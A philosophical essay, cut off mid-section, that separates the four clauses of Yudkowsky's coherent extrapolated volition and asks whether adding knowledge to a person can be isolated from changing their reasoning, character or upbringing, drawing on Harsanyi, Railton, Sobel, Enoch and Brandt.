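# Knowing more, thinking faster and becoming who we wish to be: separating the clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

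## The four clauses of Yudkowsky's formula

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI with this goal would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, came closer to their own ideals and matured in one another's company, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. It would not simply do what people ask of it today or follow a list of moral rules chosen by its programmers.

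Yudkowsky worried about giving an AI fixed goals. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A more thoughtful team might write down ten moral principles, but human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and the AI would override whatever the ten left out. The team might also be wrong about morality, as earlier generations were about slavery, and leave no way to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to refer the question of what its goals should be back to humanity. He calls the first procedure that programmers write for this the initial dynamic, and says its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Humanity's answer might be to replace the procedure with something else. He leaves aside how to build any of this, though he thought the engineering was harder than the choice of goal.

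Yudkowsky thinks a direct vote would not work because people's decisions so often work against what they want. He uses "volition" for what a person would want under stated improvements, as opposed to what the person now chooses, and "extrapolation" for working that out. In a sentence he calls poetic, he defines CEV as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The rest of the sentence covers how the wishes of many people should combine and who decides which of a person's wishes count, but only these four clauses describe changes to the people themselves. They are, in order, the knowledge clause, the reasoning clause, the character clause and the growing-up clause.

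### Diamonds, bananas and Steve

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has granted his request but left him without the diamond. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box; he wanted the diamond and named a box only as a guess about where it was; and he would have asked for box B had he known the truth. All of these descriptions favour box B, which is part of why the story is so convincing. Only the last is the knowledge clause. It compares the choice Fred makes with the choice he would make if he had a true belief instead of a false one, regardless of how he later feels.

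This is a very clean example because Fred lacks only one plain fact, which he would accept on sight, and learning it would not change his liking for diamonds, his ability to reason or his character. The step is so short that, as Yudkowsky remarks, people skip it and just say that Fred wants box B. The example doesn't show whether learning would still leave the rest of a person unchanged if there were thousands of facts to learn, or if some of them were about himself.

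Yudkowsky's example for the reasoning clause is getting a banana. You plan to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but given an extra week to think, you would see, and prefer, a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Nobody tells you anything during that week. You presumably already had the information you needed for the better plan and only had to work it out, whereas Fred could think about his boxes for a year and still not know which one holds the diamond. Yudkowsky does not describe the difference between the clauses in these words, but his two examples fit it. The distinction isn't strict, since by the end of the week you do know something new, namely that three ropes and a teddy bear will do.

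Yudkowsky also stretches the "thinking faster" clause to cover thinking smarter, which he admits is an arbitrary declaration. By thinking smarter he means fairly direct enlargements of a person's existing thought processes, such as more computing power or more neurons. Extra neurons are rather different from extra time, since nobody has much idea what they would do to a person's plans, whereas most people have some idea what a week's reflection does.

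Yudkowsky illustrates the character clause with another story about Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and see that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Celestial beings are a myth of Fred's people, but his wish to be free of hatred will predictably deepen over the years, even after he stops believing in them. If his hatred were turned down, Fred would reject the plan and look back on his earlier self with horror, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

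Facts play some part here. Fred learns that there are no celestial beings, and the observer (though not, in the story, Fred) learns Fred's real motive. But neither discovery is decisive. Fred changes his mind because his hatred is reduced, which is a change of feeling, not belief. His own wish to be rid of the hatred justifies reducing that feeling rather than some other. Yudkowsky expresses this idea by using "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were.

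The growing-up clause is the only one that Yudkowsky doesn't illustrate with a before-and-after story. He instead describes what to avoid, which is the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People develop among other people, so an extrapolation that left this out would be unrealistic. He also cares about the result, and wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer. But he thinks that, by humanity's extrapolated wishes, some social influences may not be worth modelling, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The clause therefore involves selecting among social influences as well as predicting them.

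Yudkowsky expected the clauses to reduce disagreement in different ways. Knowing more should bring people together when they disagree because they have guessed differently about simple questions of fact. Thinking faster should help when they have solved a problem badly. Becoming more like the people they wish they were should help when they disagree because of impulses that would matter less in those people. He offers no evidence for this, and later experiments are more relevant to it than his examples.

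### Distance, spread and muddle

An extrapolation can go so far that it becomes unclear in what sense the result is still Fred's. Yudkowsky proposes three measures for problems of this kind. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. The person's actual decision is at ground zero. A short-distance wish is one he would readily agree with once it was explained, like Fred's wish for box B. A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious in retrospect; Yudkowsky puts the sparing of Steve here. A long-distance wish would strike the present person as incomprehensible, rather than annoying or outrageous. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would probably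 count Fred's change of heart about Steve as a short step, no stranger than learning about the diamond. If that is right, distance depends partly on what people are used to, and a change of character need not be more distant than a change of belief.

Spread is the scatter of possible results. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. The uncertainty may come from quantum chance, unknown causes or a calculation too long to carry out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it, but would indignantly insist that you wanted it if you didn't get it. Muddle can arise even when a person lacks only one fact, such as which box holds the diamond. Fred's volition is muddled if he refuses to consider that box B might hold it, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would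 still be indignant on finding box A empty.

The character clause can increase or decrease spread. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, millions of later decisions may depend on that choice. But someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

In the first version of the proposal, these measures restrained the AI, more strongly for "do this" than for "don't". If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons no one can now follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky made these rules about influence optional before he published the essay. He kept the stricter principle that an AI facing too much spread and muddle must not guess,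 but should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

Yudkowsky's hardest case for distance begins as a question about knowledge. The question is what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would put in the code of a friendly one. Fred would need more than simple facts and background disciplines. He would also have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, learn new skills, think over the possible courses of the human species and perhaps become smarter. All this would take years. Different possible Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might recognize none of them as himself. He does already have some relevant wishes, such as that nobody turn the solar system into paperclips. Unlike in the diamond case, knowing more here involves most of the formula's other clauses.

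### Three operations on a mind

In the first of the questions printed with the essay, a reader, Christian Rovner, asked Yudkowsky how anyone could extrapolate such things, and whether the plan was to collect the wishes of present and past humans and project the trends. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would try to approximate what would happen if someone reached into your mind to upgrade it, "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", and saw what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

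The three operations differ in kind. Insertion puts a result into the mind without the person doing anything. Thinking for a year is something the person does, using what they already have. Fifty years of growing up is most of a life, and would bring new facts and a good deal of thinking even if no one had inserted the facts or scheduled the thinking. The character clause has no operation of its own. Presumably it takes effect as the person grows up, or through some direct adjustment like lowering Fred's hatred.

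The clauses look separable when listed this way. One could perform the first operation, stop, and see what the person wants. Yudkowsky does not propose this as a test, and he does not specify the order of the operations or whether each acts on the original mind or on the result of the previous one. He aimed to frame the question so that approximating its answer becomes a matter of simple fact, which an intelligent enough system could predict. But the prediction is only as definite as the operations, and someone has to specify which knowledge to add.

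### Later and earlier versions of the list

The proposal reappeared in altered form on Arbital, an online reference site. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if we "knew everything the AI knew", could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew ourselves perfectly, with better self-control or a better ability to modify ourselves. A copy on the forum LessWrong, last updated in August 2023, lists Yudkowsky among its editors, so the new wording is not an outsider's paraphrase. The purpose is also more cautious, since CEV is now a goal for a project's second AI, after a first one with a limited task.

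A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, treats the same idea as a theory of what people mean by "right". It names three core directions of extrapolation: increased knowledge, increased consideration of arguments, and increased reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. In the example for knowledge, your friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade because your friend would want that if he or she knew. In the example for arguments, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations could persuade you to give it up. In the example for reflectivity, you campaign to outlaw green shoes and believe you are acting out of goodness, but you change your mind when a printout of your emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

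The growing-up clause no longer appears in the list for humanity. It is also missing from the companion page, but that page describes extrapolation for a single individual, which would explain the omission. The knowledge clause used to cover the location of one diamond and now covers everything a superintelligence knows. That knowledge would include the results of any thinking the AI had already done, so a person who received it would also get much of the benefit of the reasoning clause.

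The green shoes are the more interesting change because the story is so close to that of Fred and Steve. In both, a person gives a noble reason for a hostile wish, and an inspection of the person's mind reveals the hostility. In 2004 the remedy was to extrapolate Fred with less hatred. On Arbital the remedy is to give the person information, in the form of a printout, and let them respond to it. A kind of knowledge now does what the character clause did before. Only self-control remains of the old clause, and Arbital acknowledges that it raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which others. Arbital also warns that even "know more", the plainest of the clauses, seems complicated and value-laden.

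Lists of this kind are older than CEV. According to Arbital, the theories of the economist John Harsanyi are among its closest academic antecedents. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi defends a form of utilitarianism on which people's own preferences are the final measure of what is good for them. He did not want their mistakes to count, so he distinguished the preferences shown in a person's behaviour from the person's true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have with "all the relevant factual information", while reasoning "with the greatest possible care" and in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". These conditions correct, respectively, for false factual beliefs, careless logic, and strong emotions that temporarily hinder rational choice.

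The first two conditions correspond closely to Yudkowsky's first two clauses. The third requires much less than the character clause, since Fred has to be calm but doesn't have to be a better person, and a cold, settled hatred of Steve could pass. Harsanyi grants that sadism, envy, resentment and malice may be among a person's true preferences, but he excludes them by a separate rule because he thinks utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others. He therefore excludes hatred on his own authority as a theorist, whereas Yudkowsky's character clause removes Fred's hatred only because Fred wishes it gone.

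Harsanyi's later definition, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), is shorter. It defines informed preferences as those a person would have with all relevant information and after making full use of it. In an example much like Fred's, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, not knowing that only medicine A works against it. Harsanyi wanted the definition to rest on information, but making "full use" of information also takes reasoning. The definition omits the earlier condition about state of mind, though two sections later Harsanyi adds a requirement that preferences be genuine, to exclude compulsive hand-washing and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable.

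Current summaries of CEV still merge the conditions. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI should promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and cite CEV as a forerunner. They say it concerns what humanity would want if it were "more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable, reflective, less confused" and had extra time to deliberate. Knowledge is one of six items in this list, at least three of the others concern reasoning, "wise" could fit under almost any clause, and growing up together is missing. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, has the shorter list "more rational, knowledgeable, and united", which replaces the process of growing up together with unity, one of its possible results. Both papers are mainly about other subjects, and a compressed list does little harm for their purposes.

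Conflating the four clauses does more harm when the extrapolated Fred wants something that the present Fred rejects. If the difference comes entirely from a fact he lacked, someone can show him the fact. If it comes from fifty years of growing up, or from a feeling that someone has weakened, it is much less obvious what anyone could show him, so it matters how adding knowledge differs from the other three changes. It also matters whether anyone can isolate the effect of added knowledge, since a person who learns new facts will think about them and may end up with different concerns. Someone must also decide which facts Fred learns, how long he thinks, which of his wishes about himself count and whose company he grows up in, so it matters which clause gives the designers the most influence over what he ends up wanting.

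## The view that adding facts is a separate and safer step

The most hopeful answer to these questions is that the knowledge clause can be separated from the other three. On this view, adding a fact corrects a mistake about the world without changing the person. Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't require deciding what kind of man he should be. An AI that only added facts would therefore take fewer liberties with people's wishes than one that also adjusted their reasoning, character or upbringing, and outsiders could check more of its work.

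### Beliefs, ends and reasoning

A simple model makes the view more exact. It divides a person into beliefs, p, the probabilities they give to the different ways the world might be; ends, u, numbers for how much they want each outcome; and a reasoning procedure, r, which uses both to make a choice. The usual r multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The knowledge clause changes p, the reasoning clause changes r and the character clause changes u. The growing-up clause presumably changes all three.

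The notation is only an aid. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that people choose differently depending on how the options are framed, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed u. But they also offer some hope for the model, because the brain has several systems for valuing things, and the one behind deliberate planning may contain something like a consistent set of ends that habit obscures in people's behavior.

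Suppose Fred gives box A a 0.7 chance of holding the diamond and box B a 0.3 chance. (These odds are illustrative; Yudkowsky gives none.) Let a diamond be worth 1 to Fred and an empty box 0. Box A is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to him, and box B is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so he asks for A. Then someone tells him that the diamond is in B. His probabilities become 0 for A and 1 for B, the boxes become worth 0 and 1, and he switches to B. Neither u nor r has changed, since a diamond is still worth 1 to him and an empty box 0, and he still does the sum in the same way.

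The model also gives a reason to think that this step is safe. Before anyone opens a box, Fred expects to get 0.7 if he takes box A without help. If a truthful helper is going to tell him where the diamond is, he expects to get 1, because he will take whichever box holds it. More generally, a person who learns the truth before choosing can still do whatever he would have done in ignorance, and can switch if he learns that another choice is better, so by his own reckoning he can't expect to lose. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. The proof assumes that the information is free and that learning it changes nothing except p, so the argument that adding facts is safe depends on the claim that it is a separate step.

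Nothing similar holds for a change in u. Suppose Steve's death is worth +1 to Fred as he is and −1 to Fred with less hatred. The two Freds may know the same things about Steve and reason in the same way, and still make opposite choices. The gentler Fred's decision is a loss when judged by the present Fred's desire to see Steve dead. Anyone who offers to weaken Fred's hatred therefore has to appeal to his wish to be free of it and explain why that wish should outrank his wish to kill.

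Fred's stated reason for killing Steve was a factual claim, that Steve hurts people. If that had been his real reason, proof that Steve was harmless would have saved Steve's life, and the case would have belonged to the knowledge clause. But his real reason was hatred, so the case belongs to the character clause. Two people could therefore give the same reason for the same plan, even though learning a fact might be enough to stop one of them and the other would need a change in character.

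### Three marks of the knowledge clause

The diamond case has three features that a defender of the view can treat as marks of the knowledge clause. First, anyone can check the added belief by opening the boxes, and the programmers' opinions don't affect what is inside. No similar check would show how much hatred Fred ought to feel. Second, Fred's existing desire for a diamond explains why he now wants box B. Third, he would readily agree once told.

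Yudkowsky calls the distance to an extrapolated volition short when the person would readily agree with it, and he gives that agreement moral weight. He thinks a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past that point, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Parents and children are among the few exceptions. Yudkowsky doesn't hold an AI to the same rule, because he thinks different kinds of agent need different precautions. But the rule explains why adding facts seems so much less presumptuous than improving someone's character, since friends tell each other facts all the time and the one who hears a fact can object.

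But Fred's agreement can count only if he would give it after hearing the fact and before anyone changed anything else about him. The Fred with less hatred also approves of sparing Steve, and if his approval were enough, any change that left a person pleased with the result would pass.

### Facts that seem to create new ends

All three marks are easy to apply when a fact only shows someone a better route to what they already want, but some facts seem to do more. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Yudkowsky's theory at the time tied the meaning of Bob's statement "abortion is wrong" to Bob's own moral standards. Chappell objected that this left Sally nothing to dispute, since she can accept that Bob's standards prohibit abortion. Yudkowsky answered that Bob himself may be mistaken about what his standards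 prohibit, because they are more like a very short computer program than a list, and Bob has no direct access to the program's enormous output.

He then sorts Bob's possible mistakes by their source. Bob may wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. As in the diamond case, correcting him might change his instrumental values (what he wants as a means to something else) but not his terminal values (what he wants for its own sake). Bob may also have formed his idea of a person while confused about the nature of consciousness. If he had been fully informed about consciousness, he would not have been tempted to define a person by "the beginning of life" or "the human kind", and he would state different rules about which things are ends in themselves.

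The remaining mistakes are less like the mistake about the diamond. Bob may have rejected his Christian upbringing but still be swayed by it, without knowing it, when he weighs the considerations about abortion. If he learned this, he would learn a fact about himself, but to stop the influence he would also have to change how he reasons or what moves him. Or Bob may believe that the word of God determines what is right. Yudkowsky calls this a metaethical mistake, meaning a mistake about what morality is, and thinks it leads Bob to adopt moral rules that he would not adopt if accurate knowledge of the universe destroyed his theory.

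Bob's confusion about consciousness is the best test of the marks, because here a kind of information appears to change what he values for its own sake. Observation can settle whether a fetus at a certain age responds to sound, but it is doubtful that it can settle what makes something a person, which nobody can find out by opening a box. Yudkowsky first says that Bob would need to be fully informed, but a few lines later he attributes this sort of mistake to a failure to consider valid moral arguments that are hard to find. Finding and weighing arguments falls under the reasoning clause.

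Whether Bob's ends explain his new view depends on how one describes his old ends. Perhaps he always cared about beings that have experiences, and used "human life" as a rough guide to where they are. His old rule would then be like Fred's guess about box A, and the information would only have corrected it. But perhaps he cared about human life as such, in which case he has lost one end and acquired another. A defender who credits Bob with the deeper end needs separate evidence for it, such as what Bob used to say about cases where human life is present without experience, or experience without human life. Otherwise one could explain any change, including the weakening of Fred's hatred, by positing a deeper end that makes it look like a correction, and this mark would exclude nothing.

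Bob probably wouldn't readily agree, either. Someone who has built a moral position on the idea of human life is unlikely to give it up in one conversation, so the change is at best medium-distance, like the sparing of Steve. If Bob does eventually agree, it will be partly because of his new values, so his agreement can't show that he kept his old ones.

Tastes are a different case. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a person who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. How pineapple would taste to him is a matter of fact. If he generally wants to eat things he enjoys, learning this fact explains why he would now choose pineapple, without his gaining a new end. But he may have to taste it before he is convinced, and it is then debatable whether he has learned a fact or undergone an experience.

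The defender can best respond to these cases by narrowing the claim, so that only additions with all three marks count as separate and safe. The location of the diamond and the medicine that cures Ron's pneumonia in Harsanyi's example qualify, but Arbital's "everything the AI knew" does not.

### Whether knowing more brings people together

In the model, two people with the same u and different p will make the same choice once both know the truth, so in this case Yudkowsky is right to expect that knowing more will make people's wishes more coherent. If their ends differ, learning the truth may leave their wishes no more coherent, or make them less so.

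Suppose Fred's neighbour wants the diamond for herself and guesses that it is in box B. While both are guessing, Fred can have box A and she can have box B, as each asked. Once they learn that the diamond is in box B, they both want that box, so their wishes conflict even though their beliefs now agree. If both had wanted the diamond to go to their village, learning the same fact would have made their wishes agree. Yudkowsky's own standard for coherence is that people's wishes add up instead of cancelling out, so agreement about the facts is not enough to meet it.

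Muehlhauser and Helm give a more ambitious example. Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither exists, their desires "may converge to some degree". Many people would dispute that premise, but even if it is true, the qualifications "may" and "to some degree" are sensible. A person who loses an object of worship could go on in many different ways, and learning that it doesn't exist doesn't determine which.

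Facts can leave a moral disagreement unresolved, as in one exchange among readers of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. One commenter did not eat steak, because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or behavioural experiments on cattle could bring the two sides into agreement. Another said no, and accepted those facts but still thought eating steak was a good idea. One exchange can't show how common such disagreements are, but the second commenter's position is consistent.

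### What anyone can check today

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* is a recent defence of the claim that outsiders can check added facts. In it, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that developers should train AI to be competent, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should let it adapt to people's differing values only above that floor. They say that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence in the words "if we knew more, thought faster". Half of their floor, accuracy and competence, is thus already part of CEV, and people can check that half now, whereas nobody can check CEV's output.

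To measure accuracy, they propose forecasting scores and calibration tests, which compare a system's confidence with how often it is right. They don't want to use people's approval, because people tend to approve of answers that fit their existing beliefs, which can be badly wrong. For instance, the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. To measure competence, they propose outcomes chosen in advance, such as whether a business plan leads to a viable business or a clinical recommendation leads to a healthier patient.

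*Position* groups the reasoning clause with the knowledge clause as the checkable part of the formula, but the view needs to separate them. Checking reasoning depends more on people's ends than checking knowledge does. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that one could score educational advice by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave the choice to the user's goal. A test of competence therefore requires some of u to be specified first, while a test of whether the diamond is in box B does not.

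Checking what the AI knows is also different from checking what Fred would want if he knew it. A good forecasting record is evidence that the AI is right about the boxes. That is enough in the diamond case, because anyone can work out what Fred will do with the information. In Bob's case, the AI could be right about every fact concerning fetuses and brains and still mispredict what Bob would conclude from them. One could check a prediction about a single fact by telling Bob and asking him, but this becomes harder as more facts are added.

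### Railton's advisor

Harsanyi's informed preferences belong to a philosophical tradition of full-information theories, and Muehlhauser and Helm place Yudkowsky's proposal there too. These theories hold that a person's good is what they would want if fully informed, or what their fully informed self would want for their actual self. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton published the best-known version of the second kind, in which the informed self acts as an advisor.

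Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him worse and that clear fluids would help. To find out what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body, psychology and circumstances, and with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids.

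The advisor matters because informed people have different needs from uninformed ones. It may be good for Fred to ask somebody about the boxes, but a Fred who already knows where the diamond is has no reason to ask, so copying the informed Fred's wishes would miss the actual Fred's need to ask. An advisor can also recommend ignorance. *Position* cites research suggesting that people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects help to sustain their motivation and well-being. A fully informed Fred might prefer his actual self to keep one of these illusions, in which case nobody could test whether Fred would readily agree without destroying the illusion. Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish if we knew more" doesn't specify whether the informed person is choosing for himself or advising someone who knows less.

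Railton wanted an account on which a person's good could not be intolerably alien to that person, and his example fits this aim. Lonnie should drink the fluids because he already wants to feel better. To this extent, Railton's theory supports the view that a person's existing ends still determine what is good for them after they learn more facts. But Lonnie-Plus also thinks and imagines without limit, so Railton has changed r along with p.

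### Why idealize at all?

The appeal to informed wishes is hard to justify, even though Lonnie's case makes it look obvious. Yudkowsky has this problem too. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give under the four conditions and "call it the right answer", so he can't defend the conditions by saying they help people detect a right answer that exists independently of their replies.

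David Enoch made this point in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His targets include subjectivists about well-being, who hold that your wanting something makes it good for you and is not just a sign that it is. Nearly all of them then say that what counts is what you would want if you were better informed. Enoch argues that they have no principled reason for this step.

Enoch compares informing people's desires to improving a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time did depend on the watch, there would be no reason to bother, since any reading would be correct. In the same way, Enoch thinks, it makes sense to inform desires if they detect what is good, but not if they create it. Subjectivists can stay with people's actual desires, which suits their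 theory but gives absurd results, such as that it is good for Lonnie to drink the milk. Or they can appeal to informed desires, which gives better results, but the reason for doing so comes from the rival theory that desires detect what is good.

Enoch considers other justifications. One is that informed desires give the right answers, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that to avoid looking ad hoc. Another, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people already try to imagine an option fully when they are unsure whether it is good for them. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his argument does not rule out a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise how people think about value. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, since many leading subjectivists had offered their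 theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's main reply is that subjectivists do want to track a fact independent of desire, but that fact is what the option would really be like, not whether it is valuable. A desire formed under a false impression is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not as it is. If wanting something makes it good for you, then it matters whether you really want that thing, and accurate information is how you find out. The reason for adding information therefore comes from within subjectivism.

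He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse his palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They could do this without knowing which flavour is in which dish, so they can't be rigging the result. Each precaution gives the person a more accurate impression of what eating that flavour would be like, and none presupposes a correct favourite. Sobel adds that full information would be a strange choice for anyone who wanted to rig a theory, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

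He also denies that people's informed desires are alien to them. If you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, then it suits you, even if you don't want it now. Visitors to a new town ask the locals where to eat, and someone who refused to ask for fear of forming desires that were not his own would be very odd.

Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all the responses people actually have. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides missed that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism does require idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

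### How much of the formula Sobel's reply defends

If Sobel is right, the knowledge clause has a justification that doesn't automatically extend to the other clauses. Telling Fred where the diamond is makes his desire fit what is in the box. If he already knows what Steve is like, weakening his hatred does not make his wishes fit the facts about Steve any better. A subjectivist who accepts Sobel's reason therefore has grounds for adding facts but, so far, none for changing anyone's character. These grounds cover only facts about the options in front of a person, so they give no reason to tell Fred everything a superintelligence knows. A cautious defender should welcome that limit. Sobel observes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people avoid false beliefs, not that they have full information.

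But for Sobel, an accurate understanding of an option includes an impression of what it would feel like to live with, as well as true beliefs about it. He borrows from Henry Sidgwick the ideal of a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual". It is far from clear that one can add such a forecast to someone's mind without changing the rest of it.

The ice cream test raises a related problem. Cleansing someone's palate and making sure he is equally hungry change his condition so that he can take in the information properly, without telling him anything new. Harsanyi similarly asked for a suitable state of mind as well as facts. Hatred could be an obstacle of the same kind. If Fred's hatred prevents him from seeing Steve as he is, Sobel's reason would justify reducing that hatred, at least long enough for Fred to see Steve properly. The knowledge clause would then justify changing Fred's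 feelings.

The most serious difficulty concerns u. The philosopher Donald Hubin has a theory that closely matches the diamond calculation. He keeps people's actual intrinsic desires (what they want for its own sake) and uses information only to find the means to them. Enoch objects that Hubin also needs a reason for counting some actual desires and not others. Sobel has some sympathy for Hubin's approach, but his own defence of idealization lets information change intrinsic desires too, on the grounds that a desire that would disappear once the person learned the truth about its object was never fully a desire for that object. A defender of the knowledge clause who relies on this argument can no longer say that u will stay the same. The defender also cannot use the calculation that made the helper's offer attractive to Fred, because it depended on his wanting the same things after he learned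 the truth as he did before.

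## The view that facts change the person who learns them

Critics of full-information theories think this difficulty with u is widespread. They argue that nobody can give a person much information without changing the person in other ways, because learning facts also affects what people want, what they pay attention to and sometimes what they can feel. An AI that tried only to inform Fred could therefore end up consulting someone rather different from him.

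The critics accept the simple cases. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with three. He would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison rather than water, and stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney rather than the accused. He would also be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. These cases work like Fred's boxes, since one sentence is enough to change Loeb's mind and his existing desires explain the change. The critics are concerned with information that doesn't fit into a sentence or does more than correct a belief.

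### Vivid facts

Knowing a fact often has little influence on what people do. A smoker may correctly state his risk of lung cancer and still light another cigarette. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to address this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the person in this process draws on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. He then vividly and repeatedly represents to himself every item of this information that would have a specific effect on his desires. Brandt considered this reflection "value-free".

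Vividness adds salience, which the model of beliefs, ends and reasoning leaves out. Salience is how heavily a prospect weighs on someone when they choose. After visiting a cancer ward, the smoker may estimate his risk the same and want to live just as much, but the prospect of cancer weighs on him more. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories of this kind, lists access to all relevant information and vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts as separate examples of idealization. Yudkowsky's "knew more" doesn't specify whether the extrapolated smoker can merely recite the figure or has visited the ward.

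Velleman objects that no way of representing a fact is neutral. A person has to represent it in words, pictures or some other form, and different forms can move him differently. In research on framing, for example, people tend to find an operation less attractive when they hear that 10 of every 100 patients die than when they hear that 90 of every 100 survive, although the two statements are equivalent. Brandt's patient may come to want the operation if he repeats the survival figure to himself every morning, and to dread it if he repeats the death figure. He could repeat both, but then he would have to decide how often to repeat each and which to hear last. The facts about the operation don't settle this, so the question of what he would want if he vividly represented the facts may have no single answer.

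Sobel's defence of idealization suggests a reply. Sobel wants information to give people an accurate impression of what an option would be like, so a defender could choose whichever form of the information does this best. This works quite well for tastes. If a description of pineapple leads someone to expect something like a lemon, a bite of pineapple would show that the description is bad. But no experience corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of dying, or to the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths in a distant country, so there is nothing to check a representation against. Velleman's objection is strongest for facts of this kind.

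An AI might also avoid the problem by never presenting the facts to anyone. Yudkowsky has described extrapolation in roughly this way: the AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own and runs the model again. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach believing it is water would then be counted as wanting water. In such a model a new fact only changes p, so it has no wording or vividness. But the method depends on separating values from beliefs, and Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. If the smoker's behaviour depends partly on salience, the AI has to either leave salience as it was or decide how much weight each fact should have.

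None of this affects the diamond case. Suppose Fred multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, as before, and then by a weight, s, for salience. Once he knows the diamond is in box B, that box is worth 1 × 1 × s = s to him and box A is worth 0. He will choose B for any s above zero, however vividly he learns where the diamond is. Only one of his ends is at stake, so extra attention to it can't change the order of his options. Salience matters when several ends compete for attention.

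### Effects that are not reasons

Even if everyone agreed on how to present each fact, a true fact presented that way could still change a person's desires without giving the person any reason to change them.

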